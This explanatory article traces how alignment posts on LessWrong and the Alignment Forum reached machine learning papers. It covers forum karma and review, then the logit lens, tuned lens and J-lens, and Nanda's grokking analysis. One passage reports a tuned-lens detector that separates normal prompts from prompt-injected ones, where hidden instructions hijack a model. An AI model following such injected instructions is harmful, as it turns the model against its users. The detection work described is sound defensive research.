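# How alignment research posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum reaches the machine learning literature

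## The forums, peer review and the ways a post can reach the literature

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked websites where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Posts appear there without formal peer review, in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Many alignment researchers have posted a result on one of these sites before writing a paper about it, and some never wrote the paper. Academics have cited some posts directly. Other posts became conference papers or introduced methods that researchers unconnected to the author developed further. Sometimes university researchers reached much the same finding, apparently without knowing about the post.

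### LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality. *LessWrong FAQ* (Ruby, 2019) traces it to Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and others had written since 2006. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written by the site's lead moderator, Yudkowsky started the site partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI.

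Anyone can open an account. Moderators read each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, and they hold new users who write about AI to a particularly high standard. After that, members post what they like, under their own name or a username, and readers respond with votes and comments.

A post's karma is the running total of its votes, and a vote counts for more if the voter has earned more karma on past posts and comments. According to jimrandomh's *Vote Strength* (April 2024), an ordinary vote counts for one point from a new account and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, counts for one point from a new account, six from a user with 1,000 karma, and at most 16, which requires 500,000 karma. Ten strong votes from users with 25,000 karma each therefore add 100 points to a post, as much as 100 ordinary votes from new accounts.

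The front page ranks posts by score and recency, so posts with high karma get more readers. Karma is harder to interpret as a sign of quality, because Ruby asks users to vote up whatever they want to see more of, and a post can be interesting and wrong. (Comments have a separate vote for agreement, but posts don't.) A score of 200 means that established users valued a post, but they may not have rerun the experiment. The comment section is the closest thing to a referee's report. A reader may find an error there, and the author may answer publicly within the hour. But no one has to comment, so a technical post can get many votes and very little checking.

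### The Alignment Forum and the decision against a journal

The Alignment Forum is a smaller site within LessWrong. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI ran for highly technical discussion of a single approach to alignment. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board, the old site dated from around 2015, and the new one opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold (2018) justified the change on the grounds that the old site was awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to enter, and that researchers with other approaches needed somewhere to talk to each other. He also thought that only a "semi-private forum" could meet some of the field's needs.

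The Alignment Forum is semi-private in the sense that anyone can read it but few people can post. The LessWrong team, which also runs the Forum, estimated that it had about 50 to 100 members in its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Members post without review and can promote other people's work from LessWrong to the Forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership. In reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a complaint from a researcher whom the moderators had turned down, an administrator said that they accept almost no applications and prefer to invite people. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly. The Forum promises a decision within three days on its *AF Non Member Submission Success* page, and the submission is visible on LessWrong in the meantime.

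Every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong too, where anyone with an account can comment. The Forum itself shows only comments that members wrote or that members or administrators promoted. The two sites keep separate karma totals. In a comment on Arnold's announcement, one LessWrong user objected that this created a visible status hierarchy on the site. The counter-argument was that specialists needed a focused discussion that newcomers could still watch.

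In the launch text, which the EA Forum entry reproduces, the Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could now offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They wanted to coordinate many researchers who were spread across many organisations and took significantly different approaches. The 2021 FAQ also cited immediate publication, easy linking, and a "distributed rating of quality", which the team described as peer review. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) named a core goal of making it easier for new people to start technical alignment research.

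The founders' claim about speed is easy to accept. Their claim that forum review is more comprehensive depends on whether competent readers turn up, and a forum has no equivalent of a journal editor whose job is to find them. Eight years later, some people in the same community thought this gap was serious enough to start a journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, argued that forums and preprint servers escape the slowness of academic venues "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". A second post with the same title argues more sharply that forum work often lacks deep expert review unless it is among the very most popular. The journal's founders have a venue to promote, and they criticize conferences about as harshly as forums. But their complaint fits how forum voting works, since posts that already have attention get more of it. The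 journal began inviting selected authors in 2026, and according to *The Alignment Journal*, its editors require each submission to be on a public repository already. They want to add certification to fast publication without replacing it.

### The usual path in machine learning

Machine learning researchers already had a fast way to share their work, so speed alone is a weaker reason to use a forum. They upload papers to arXiv, an online repository where a paper usually appears within days as a preprint, meaning that no referee has yet approved it. ArXiv's moderators can refuse a submission that doesn't belong there or doesn't look like research, but they don't assess whether it is right.

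Most authors then send the paper to one of three large annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Conferences in this field have the prestige that journals have in others. Several reviewers, who are not told the authors' names, write reports, and the authors reply in writing. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the exchange and recommends a decision. The process takes roughly four months. ICLR puts its reviews online, including those of most papers it rejects, so outsiders can sometimes read the reviewers' objections. The founders of the alignment journal complain, in *An Alignment Journal*, that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that conferences favour short-term gains in capability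 over understanding.

Other researchers rarely wait for the reviewers' decision before citing a preprint they can use. If a conference later accepts the paper, the reference changes from arXiv to the conference. Citations show what a paper builds on, and hiring committees and funders count them.

A forum post fits badly into this system. It has no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to papers. It may have two web addresses, one on each site, and an author known only by a username. It also isn't fixed. In a comment on Arnold's announcement, Habryka told a user that authors can always move a post back to their drafts, which takes it out of public view. ArXiv, by contrast, keeps every version of a paper with its date.

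### Four routes from post to paper

A forum post can reach the research literature by four routes, and one post may take several of them.

In the simplest case, a paper cites the post itself, with a web address where the conference name would normally go. The reference list shows whether a paper does this but gives little indication of how much the post mattered. Judging that requires reading the sentence around the citation, because a passing mention in a survey of related work is a much weaker sign than an experiment that runs the post's method.

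In conversion, a post's authors or their collaborators rewrite it as a preprint or conference paper. Some users expected this from the beginning, and one asked in the beta thread for better handling of mathematical notation because "some of content of these essays will eventually make its way into actual papers". The evidence for conversion is usually good, since the two documents may share author names, one may link to the other, or a footnote or acknowledgement may mention the earlier version. Conversion also obscures where an idea started, because later researchers tend to cite the paper and the post disappears from reference lists.

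Other people may extend the work by applying the method to new models, fixing a fault in it, or turning a single observation into a systematic study. A citation is some evidence of this, but the later paper's methods section, reused code and a borrowed name for the technique are better. Citation, conversion and extension are all forms of uptake, the use of a post's idea, method or finding outside the forums, which can also occur without a citation.

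The remaining route is independent rediscovery, in which academics reach the same result without knowing of the post. The result enters the literature, but not from the forum. This route is the hardest of the four to establish. A paper that appeared before the post cannot have taken anything from the published version. If the paper came later, the dates are weaker evidence, because projects often run for months before publication and two groups can work on the same problem without knowing it. A statement by the authors that they learned of the post only after finishing is the most direct evidence available, but it is self-interested. ArXiv keeps earlier versions of papers, which can show whether a reference to the post was there from the first upload or was added later, perhaps after a reader complained.

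A missing citation is weak evidence that a post had no influence on a paper. A researcher may hear an idea in a talk or from a colleague and never see the post, or may learn it from a paper that drew on the post and cite only that paper. Some authors read the post but don't cite it because they don't regard a blog as a citable source, or expect that reviewers won't. A citation doesn't prove influence either, since authors may cite a post as a courtesy after finding it once their own work was complete.

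The two populations also overlap. Several people who published early results on the forums belonged to small research organisations or to training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, who often worked at universities or AI companies. Two groups with different affiliations may therefore share a supervisor or a funder. Confusingly, alignment researchers also call someone "independent" if they work outside a university or AI company, often on a personal grant, even if their results depend heavily on other people's.

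### How a language model computes its next word

Most of the posts that reached the literature concern the insides of language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they share a small vocabulary.

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up each token of the text in a large table, the embedding, which contains a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. In small GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers.

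The vectors then pass through the model's twelve layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets the vector at one position draw on information from earlier positions in the text, and another step that processes each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

A layer does not replace the vector that enters it. It computes a change and adds it:

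*new vector = old vector + the layer's output*

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it contains the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and its length is always 768. A researcher can therefore read the vector partway through and compare it with vectors from other depths.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the vector and the token's row. A high score means that the vector and the row point in similar directions. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the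 total. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each token has the same vector at input and output.

A list of 768 numbers also describes a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and much interpretability research rests on the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. For example, if there is a direction for French text, the activations for a French sentence should lie further along it than those for an English one. Researchers can test this by measuring how far an activation extends along the direction (reading). They can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output turns French (writing). Writing is the stronger test because a direction can correlate with a concept without affecting what the model does.

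The idea that models represent concepts as directions predates the current generation of models. Work on word vectors in 2013 found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The idea remains a productive working assumption, but it does not always hold. Researchers have found models that place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture.

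## The logit lens: a post that academics cite directly

In August 2020 the pseudonymous LessWrong user nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, a way to see what GPT-2 would predict if its computation stopped partway through. The method needs no training, and anyone with access to a model's activations can run it in a few lines of code. Academic papers cite the post itself, usually as "nostalgebraist (2020)". Researchers have since developed two methods to correct the lens's faults.

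### How the lens works

Because GPT-2's residual stream is a running sum, the vector at the end of the network equals the vector at any earlier layer plus everything the later layers add. Call the earlier vector *h*, the sum of the later additions *r*, and the unembedding matrix *U*. The model's scores for the next token are then

*scores = U · norm(h + r)*

where *norm* is the rescaling step just before the unembedding. The logit lens leaves out *r*:

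*scores = U · norm(h)*

The softmax turns these scores into a probability distribution over the vocabulary for the chosen layer. (The post's version also skipped a learned adjustment that follows the rescaling, but later papers include it.) Repeating this for every layer and position in a text produces a table, with layers up the side, words along the bottom and the most probable next token in each cell.

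The table isn't guaranteed to make sense. The post describes a hypothetical model that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vectors it receives. Its predictions would be identical to GPT-2's, but the lens would produce gibberish. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work like this. Each layer only adds to the existing vector, so training can easily leave the coordinates unchanged. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is larger for one big change than for several small ones. For example, a single change of size 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 1 add 10 in total. Both favour gradual movement towards the answer in one shared set of coordinates.

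### What the post found in GPT-2

Most of the examples come from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The predictions at early layers were usually wrong, but many were sensible. After "GPT-3, an", where the abstract continues with "autoregressive", some layers ranked "enormous" or "massive" first. After the next token, "aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive". After "175", where the abstract continues with "billion", the intermediate layers ranked "million" first and the final layer ranked a comma first. A second set of plots showed how highly the model's final choice ranked at each layer. In most cases, the number of tokens ranked above it had fallen sharply by the middle of the network.

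The post's more surprising claim concerned the input. At each position GPT-2 starts with the vector for the current token and has to end with a prediction of the next one. The author had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers the output, with a gradual changeover between them. Instead, the lens almost never showed the input token, even in the early layers. The post's main evidence was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

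*KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all tokens of P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token))*

The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, is zero when they match, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P. Measured against the model's final output, the divergence fell sharply at the first layer and then declined smoothly. The author concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately.

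A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance. It is asymmetric. If P gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.99 and 0.01, KL(P‖Q) is about 2.3 bits and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.9. It also violates the triangle inequality, so a layer can be close to both the input and the output even if those two are far apart. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output.

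The new plots still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. Many input tokens ranked in the hundreds or thousands at later layers, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. GPT-2 therefore kept more of its input than the post had implied, and in an addendum the author called the earlier picture of a path from input to output misleading. The overview at the top still contains the original claim, so readers who stop there miss the qualification.

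The addendum also helped explain a puzzle from the original post. One test text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", and its second sentence repeated the phrase "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the lens showed that prediction only in the very last layers. If GPT-2 had discarded the first "plasma", it was unclear how it could predict the second. The comparison with the input showed that the layers preserved the first "plasma" strikingly well. The author guessed that GPT-2 preserves rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this explanation.

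According to the post, its author had not seen the observation made elsewhere. A commenter later found a paper from a few months before the post, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, which applied essentially the same technique to BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. The commenter asked people who cite the post to consider citing the paper too. The commenter also guessed that this is the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked for statistics, but nobody in the thread supplied any.

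### The tuned lens

In May 2021 the author linked a new notebook that applied the lens to other models. The lens failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-3. GPT-Neo also has a residual stream, so having one is evidently not enough to keep the coordinates stable. The notebook partly fixed the problem by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation and skipping only the layers before it.

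Two years later, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) studied these failures systematically. Even with the last layer included, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for one GPT-Neo model before layer 21. On the open multilingual model BLOOM and the smallest version of Meta's OPT, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, the opposite of what the post reported for GPT-2.

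They also found that the lens was biased. They averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's real predictions. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does. For GPT-Neo the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. The equivalent gap between a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, was 0.0068 bits. The bias undermines a natural way of reading the table, as a record of the model's beliefs changing as evidence comes in. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance, and the logit lens's predictions do. (For this principle the paper cites Ramsey, de Finetti and a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky.)

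Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two causes. Leaving out *r* amounts to assuming that the later layers add nothing, but in some models they add a large amount on average. The coordinates also drift, so a direction can have one meaning at layer 10 and another at layer 30. As the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the accompanying software, explains, the vectors may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both problems:

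*scores = U · norm(A·h + b)*

Each layer has its own matrix *A*, which converts that layer's coordinates to those of the final layer, and its own vector *b*, which stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers. Together they form an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. *A* starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*, not the language model, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own output, even when that output is wrong, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts about text that the model never learned. A full set of maps takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

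The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and a lens trained on one model transferred well to a chatbot built from that model.

The practical benefits were less consistent. One experiment tested whether the sequence of predictions across layers could reveal a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the input to hijack the model. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a detector using the tuned lens separated normal from hijacked prompts perfectly, scoring 1.00, while the same detector scored 0.61 with the logit lens (0.5 is chance). But on science exam questions, the logit lens did slightly better. An existing method that uses the activations of a single middle layer did well throughout, and the tuned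 lens clearly beat it on only one of nine tasks.

The authors came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that builds open language models), FAR.AI (an alignment nonprofit), and universities in Toronto, Boston and Berkeley. Some of the people extending the post were therefore part of the alignment community, and they thank nostalgebraist, who wrote the post, for discussions that led to the paper. The paper doesn't appear to have passed peer review either. FAR.AI's page for it gives an arXiv reference and lists no conference or journal.

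### Who else used it

Several groups applied the lens to the model's weights instead of its activations. The second step in each layer adds a weighted combination of stored vectors to the running total, and multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix shows which words it promotes. Geva and colleagues (2022) used the lens this way, and Dar and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to other weight matrices. Belrose and colleagues also list Millidge and Black (2022), a forum post.

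Other researchers used the lens to follow a computation through a model's layers. Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models a few worked examples with wrong answers before asking a question. Predictions read from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final output, which suggests that the later layers were copying the errors. Halawi also co-wrote the tuned lens paper, which reproduced the result on models that the logit lens did not work on. Wendler and colleagues fed models text in languages other than English and found that the middle layers decoded to English words. Researchers have also applied the lens to models that process images, decoding the vectors for patches of a picture into words.

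Other methods change what the model writes. DoLa, a 2023 technique for reducing factual errors, compares the distribution read from an early layer with the one at the final layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen between them. It reads the early layer in essentially the same way as the logit lens. But researchers had been taking predictions from intermediate layers for years in work on "early exiting", which saves computation by stopping a network once its answer is good enough. The similarity therefore does not by itself show that the idea for DoLa came from the post.

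Direct citation is easier to establish. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, credits "nostalgebraist [2020]" with introducing the technique. Kongmanee, an independent researcher in Toronto, gave GPT-2 questions along with three or five documents, one of which contained the answer. The lens showed the layer at which the correct token first ranked highest and the later layer at which it stayed there. On average, the gap between these layers was widest, and accuracy lowest, when the answer was in a middle document. This is a preprint about one small model, and it is framed as a contribution to AI safety, so it is weak evidence of interest outside the alignment community. A course chapter from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, is somewhat better evidence. It credits the first attempt on a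 GPT-like model to "an anonymous blog post" on LessWrong.

### Anthropic's J-lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic announced a successor to the logit lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *A global workspace in language models*. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), argues that language models keep a small set of concepts available to reason with and report on, much as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. The J-lens identifies those concepts.

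The method starts from a question about cause. If a researcher nudged the vector at some layer very slightly, how would the final-layer vector change? The answer is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian, which has one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. The Jacobian depends on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 text samples. For each position they include the effect on the final vectors at that position and at every later one. With the averaged matrix *J* for a given layer, the lens is

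*scores = U · norm(J·h)*

The logit lens is the special case where *J* is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, because little computation remains. They diverge earlier in the network, where the logit lens's assumption of shared coordinates is least accurate.

The J-lens also averages over later positions, so it is meant to show words that the current vector makes the model more likely to say now or later, while the logit lens is meant to show the next token. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly in the Anthropic paper's numerical tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later tokens.

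Like the tuned lens, the J-lens multiplies the activation by a matrix specific to the layer. But the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, and it can use any correlation that helps. One question required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first.

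Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model should compute. The J-lens recovered the concepts best on all six, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two, and the tuned lens came last overall. At predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The comparison also qualifies the tuned lens's earlier success. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant *b*, which is the same for every input and so adds no information about the activation.

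### Reading an activation and explaining an output

The logit lens alone can't establish that a word appearing at layer 20 is a step toward the answer, though all of these tables are easy to read that way. It shows that an activation lies in a direction that the unembedding would turn into a certain word, but the later layers may ignore that direction. Kongmanee also raises the converse problem, that a layer can contain information in a form the lens misses, and that a middle layer may be doing work that has nothing to do with the next token. In the original post, the author described the method as a partial tool and chose the word "lens" because the method extracts only some of the information in the activations.

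The best reply is to change the activations as well as read them. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens at one layer of a small Pythia model, then erased each one from the model's own activations. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. Some similar evidence supports the logit lens. Li and colleagues used it to find the intermediate step in two-step questions, then changed the model's answer by altering the activations along the decoded direction.

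The J-lens is more plausibly causal because it uses derivatives, which measure effects. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". On the questions with intermediate steps, erasing a J-lens direction disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens direction. So the logit lens's directions also affect what the model does, but they match its representations less closely than the J-lens's directions do.

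This evidence has limits. The Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change averaged over many texts, which may differ from the effect of a large change in a particular text. The J-lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. At any layer, the few J-lens directions active at a time together account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Outside tests have had mixed results so far. The review Anthropic requested reports successful replications on an open model, but failures on poetry and arithmetic. It also distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that connects them. The lens can show that "Mars" came before "red" and that the answer depended on it, but researchers still have to trace the attention and processing steps in between to learn how the layers got from one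 to the other.

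## The grokking analysis: refused by arXiv as a post, accepted by ICLR as a paper

Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking is a case of conversion, and Nanda described the process in forum comments as it happened. Grokking is a delay in learning. A neural network trained on a small set of examples soon gets all of them right but fails on examples it has not seen, which normally means it has memorised the answers. With further training on the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen ones eventually jumps to near-perfect. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022, in small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) worked out what one such network had learned and how it got there in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, posted on 15 August 2022.

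Nanda had no university or company employer at the time. He wrote in *Interlude*, a note on his website, that he had left Anthropic a few months earlier and had been "poking around at some independent research". At Anthropic he had worked on interpretability with Chris Olah, and he later credited Olah's mentorship with making the project possible. A grant programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supported the work. Tom Lieberum, also an independent researcher, had reproduced grokking in a simpler network and noticed that its internal values rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda did the rest of the analysis and wrote the post. The AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) described him as still independent when it interviewed him, and he later joined Google DeepMind.

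### Addition on a circle

The network's task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network was a one-layer transformer with vectors of 128 numbers and 512 neurons in the step after attention. Nanda trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

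Nanda found that the trained network adds numbers by placing them around a circle and rotating, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For a whole number *k*, let *w = 2πk/113*. The embedding converts each input *a* into a cosine and a sine:

*a → cos(wa), sin(wa)*

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle *wa*. The network doesn't have to calculate them, because the embedding can store any value for each of the 113 inputs. The attention step and the neurons then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

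*cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)*

This gives the point at angle *w(a+b)*. To read off the answer, the network scores each candidate *c* by how closely its angle matches:

*score(c) = cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)*

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number moves it round the circle a whole number of times.

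The products in the middle step are the difficult part. A transformer mostly adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights, while the identities require multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. The network gets some of these products from attention and the rest from its neurons, which apply a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives an approximation that shows how this is possible:

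*ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695·cos(wa) + 0.695·cos(wb) + 0.43·cos(wa)·cos(wb)*

The last term is one of the products that the network needs. The unwanted terms cancel when the network combines many neurons.

Take 60 + 70 with *k* = 14, a frequency that the trained network used. After removing full turns, 60 lies at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. Their cosines are −0.914 and −0.468, and their sines are 0.405 and −0.884. The identities give

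*cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.79*

*sin(w(a+b)) = (0.405)(−0.468) + (−0.914)(−0.884) = 0.62*

This is the point at 38.2°, which is also where 17 lies, so 17 scores 1. But 9 and 25 are only 3.2° away on either side and score 0.998, almost a tie. The network breaks the tie by doing the same calculation at five frequencies and adding the results. With equal weight on each frequency, the scores are:

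| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The frequencies seem arbitrary and vary between training runs.

### Testing the explanation

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, gave several kinds of evidence that the network uses the algorithm attributed to it. The algorithm's neatness and correct answers would not be enough to show this.

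They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those. If the network had been working in some other way, the sizes should have been fairly even. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. A weighted sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's final scores, a table of 113 × 113 × 113 numbers.

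Nanda and colleagues got stronger evidence by deleting parts of the computation (ablation) and measuring the loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), so lower is better. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, and deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When they kept only the components at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. In another test, they removed only the ten directions that the algorithm uses (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the neurons' output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

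This evidence is unusually complete for interpretability research. But Nanda writes in the post that he could not explain a group of neurons that fire on every input, and that he did not investigate a small further change in the network around epoch 43,000.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and three phases

Once Nanda knew the final algorithm, he could check how much of it was already present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. He used two measures, both of which start by writing the network's scores as a sum of waves in the two inputs.

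Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the terms for *cos(w(a+b))* and *sin(w(a+b))* at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A memorised solution should be spread across all the frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect it. A network that relies on the general algorithm should do much worse. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network is using the general algorithm even on its training examples.

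The two measures divide training into three phases. Nanda and colleagues call epochs 0 to 1,400 *memorisation*. Training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, so the network is not yet using the key frequencies. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, and epochs 1,400 to 9,400 are *circuit formation*. Training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall as the network gradually switches from recalling answers to calculating them. In *cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, test loss suddenly drops and so does the total size of the weights.

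The sudden improvement therefore comes after the network has built the algorithm. Until cleanup, the memorised solution still contributes to the scores and makes the answers on unseen pairs worse. Weight decay removes it because the general algorithm does the same job with smaller weights. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, the network did not grok this task.

This was evidence against an earlier proposal by the researcher Beren Millidge that a network drifts at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Random drift would not produce thousands of epochs of steady progress in one direction. But Nanda could not have used the measures to forecast the jump, because computing either one required knowing which five frequencies the finished network would use. The paper acknowledges that it has no general way to predict when such a transition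 will happen.

Readers objected in the comments. One asked why training would strengthen the general algorithm while it was still too weak to be useful, since weight decay penalises larger weights. Nanda replied that the network was probably weakening its memorised solution at the same time, but said he had not looked closely enough to be confident. Another commenter argued that the sudden transition was an artefact of AdamW, the optimiser Nanda had used, but withdrew the argument in January 2023 after noticing that it rested on an unstated and mostly false assumption.

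### Two refusals and an acceptance

In August 2022, in an Alignment Forum discussion about putting more forum work on arXiv, Nanda commented that he was paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning authors use. He also tried a cheaper method, uploading a PDF printed from the web page, but arXiv refused it. According to the notice he pasted into the thread, arXiv does not accept submissions of the type "Blog post".

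Another commenter blamed the formatting and reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently had a good opinion of the analysis itself. A third agreed, saying that the content was clearly suitable for arXiv and that the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions. But arXiv later refused the LaTeX version too. Nanda said he had received no explanation, which he thought was fair given how many submissions arXiv must get. He gave up for the time being.

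The second refusal suggests that typesetting was not the only problem, although a post set in LaTeX can still read like a post. Dietterich's opinion is second-hand, and it does not explain why other moderators made their decisions.

By the time arXiv published the work in January 2023, it had changed substantially. Nanda and Lieberum had three new co-authors: Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jess Smith, an independent researcher. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Steinhardt had the idea of presenting the work in terms of progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Chan did much of the technical writing and tested whether the results held for other networks, and Smith ran experiments with different starting weights and designs.

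The argument also changed. The post's main claim was that grokking is deeply connected to "phase changes", abrupt improvements that Nanda suspected also occur throughout the training of large models. The paper leads with the progress measures and focuses on results from the small networks. It reduced the post's five overlapping stages of training to three phases with definite boundaries. It also renamed "trig loss" restricted loss, and changed excluded loss to remove all five frequencies together instead of one at a time. But the version that arXiv rejected twice already contained the algorithm, the key frequencies and the central numerical check, which made up most of what ICLR later accepted.

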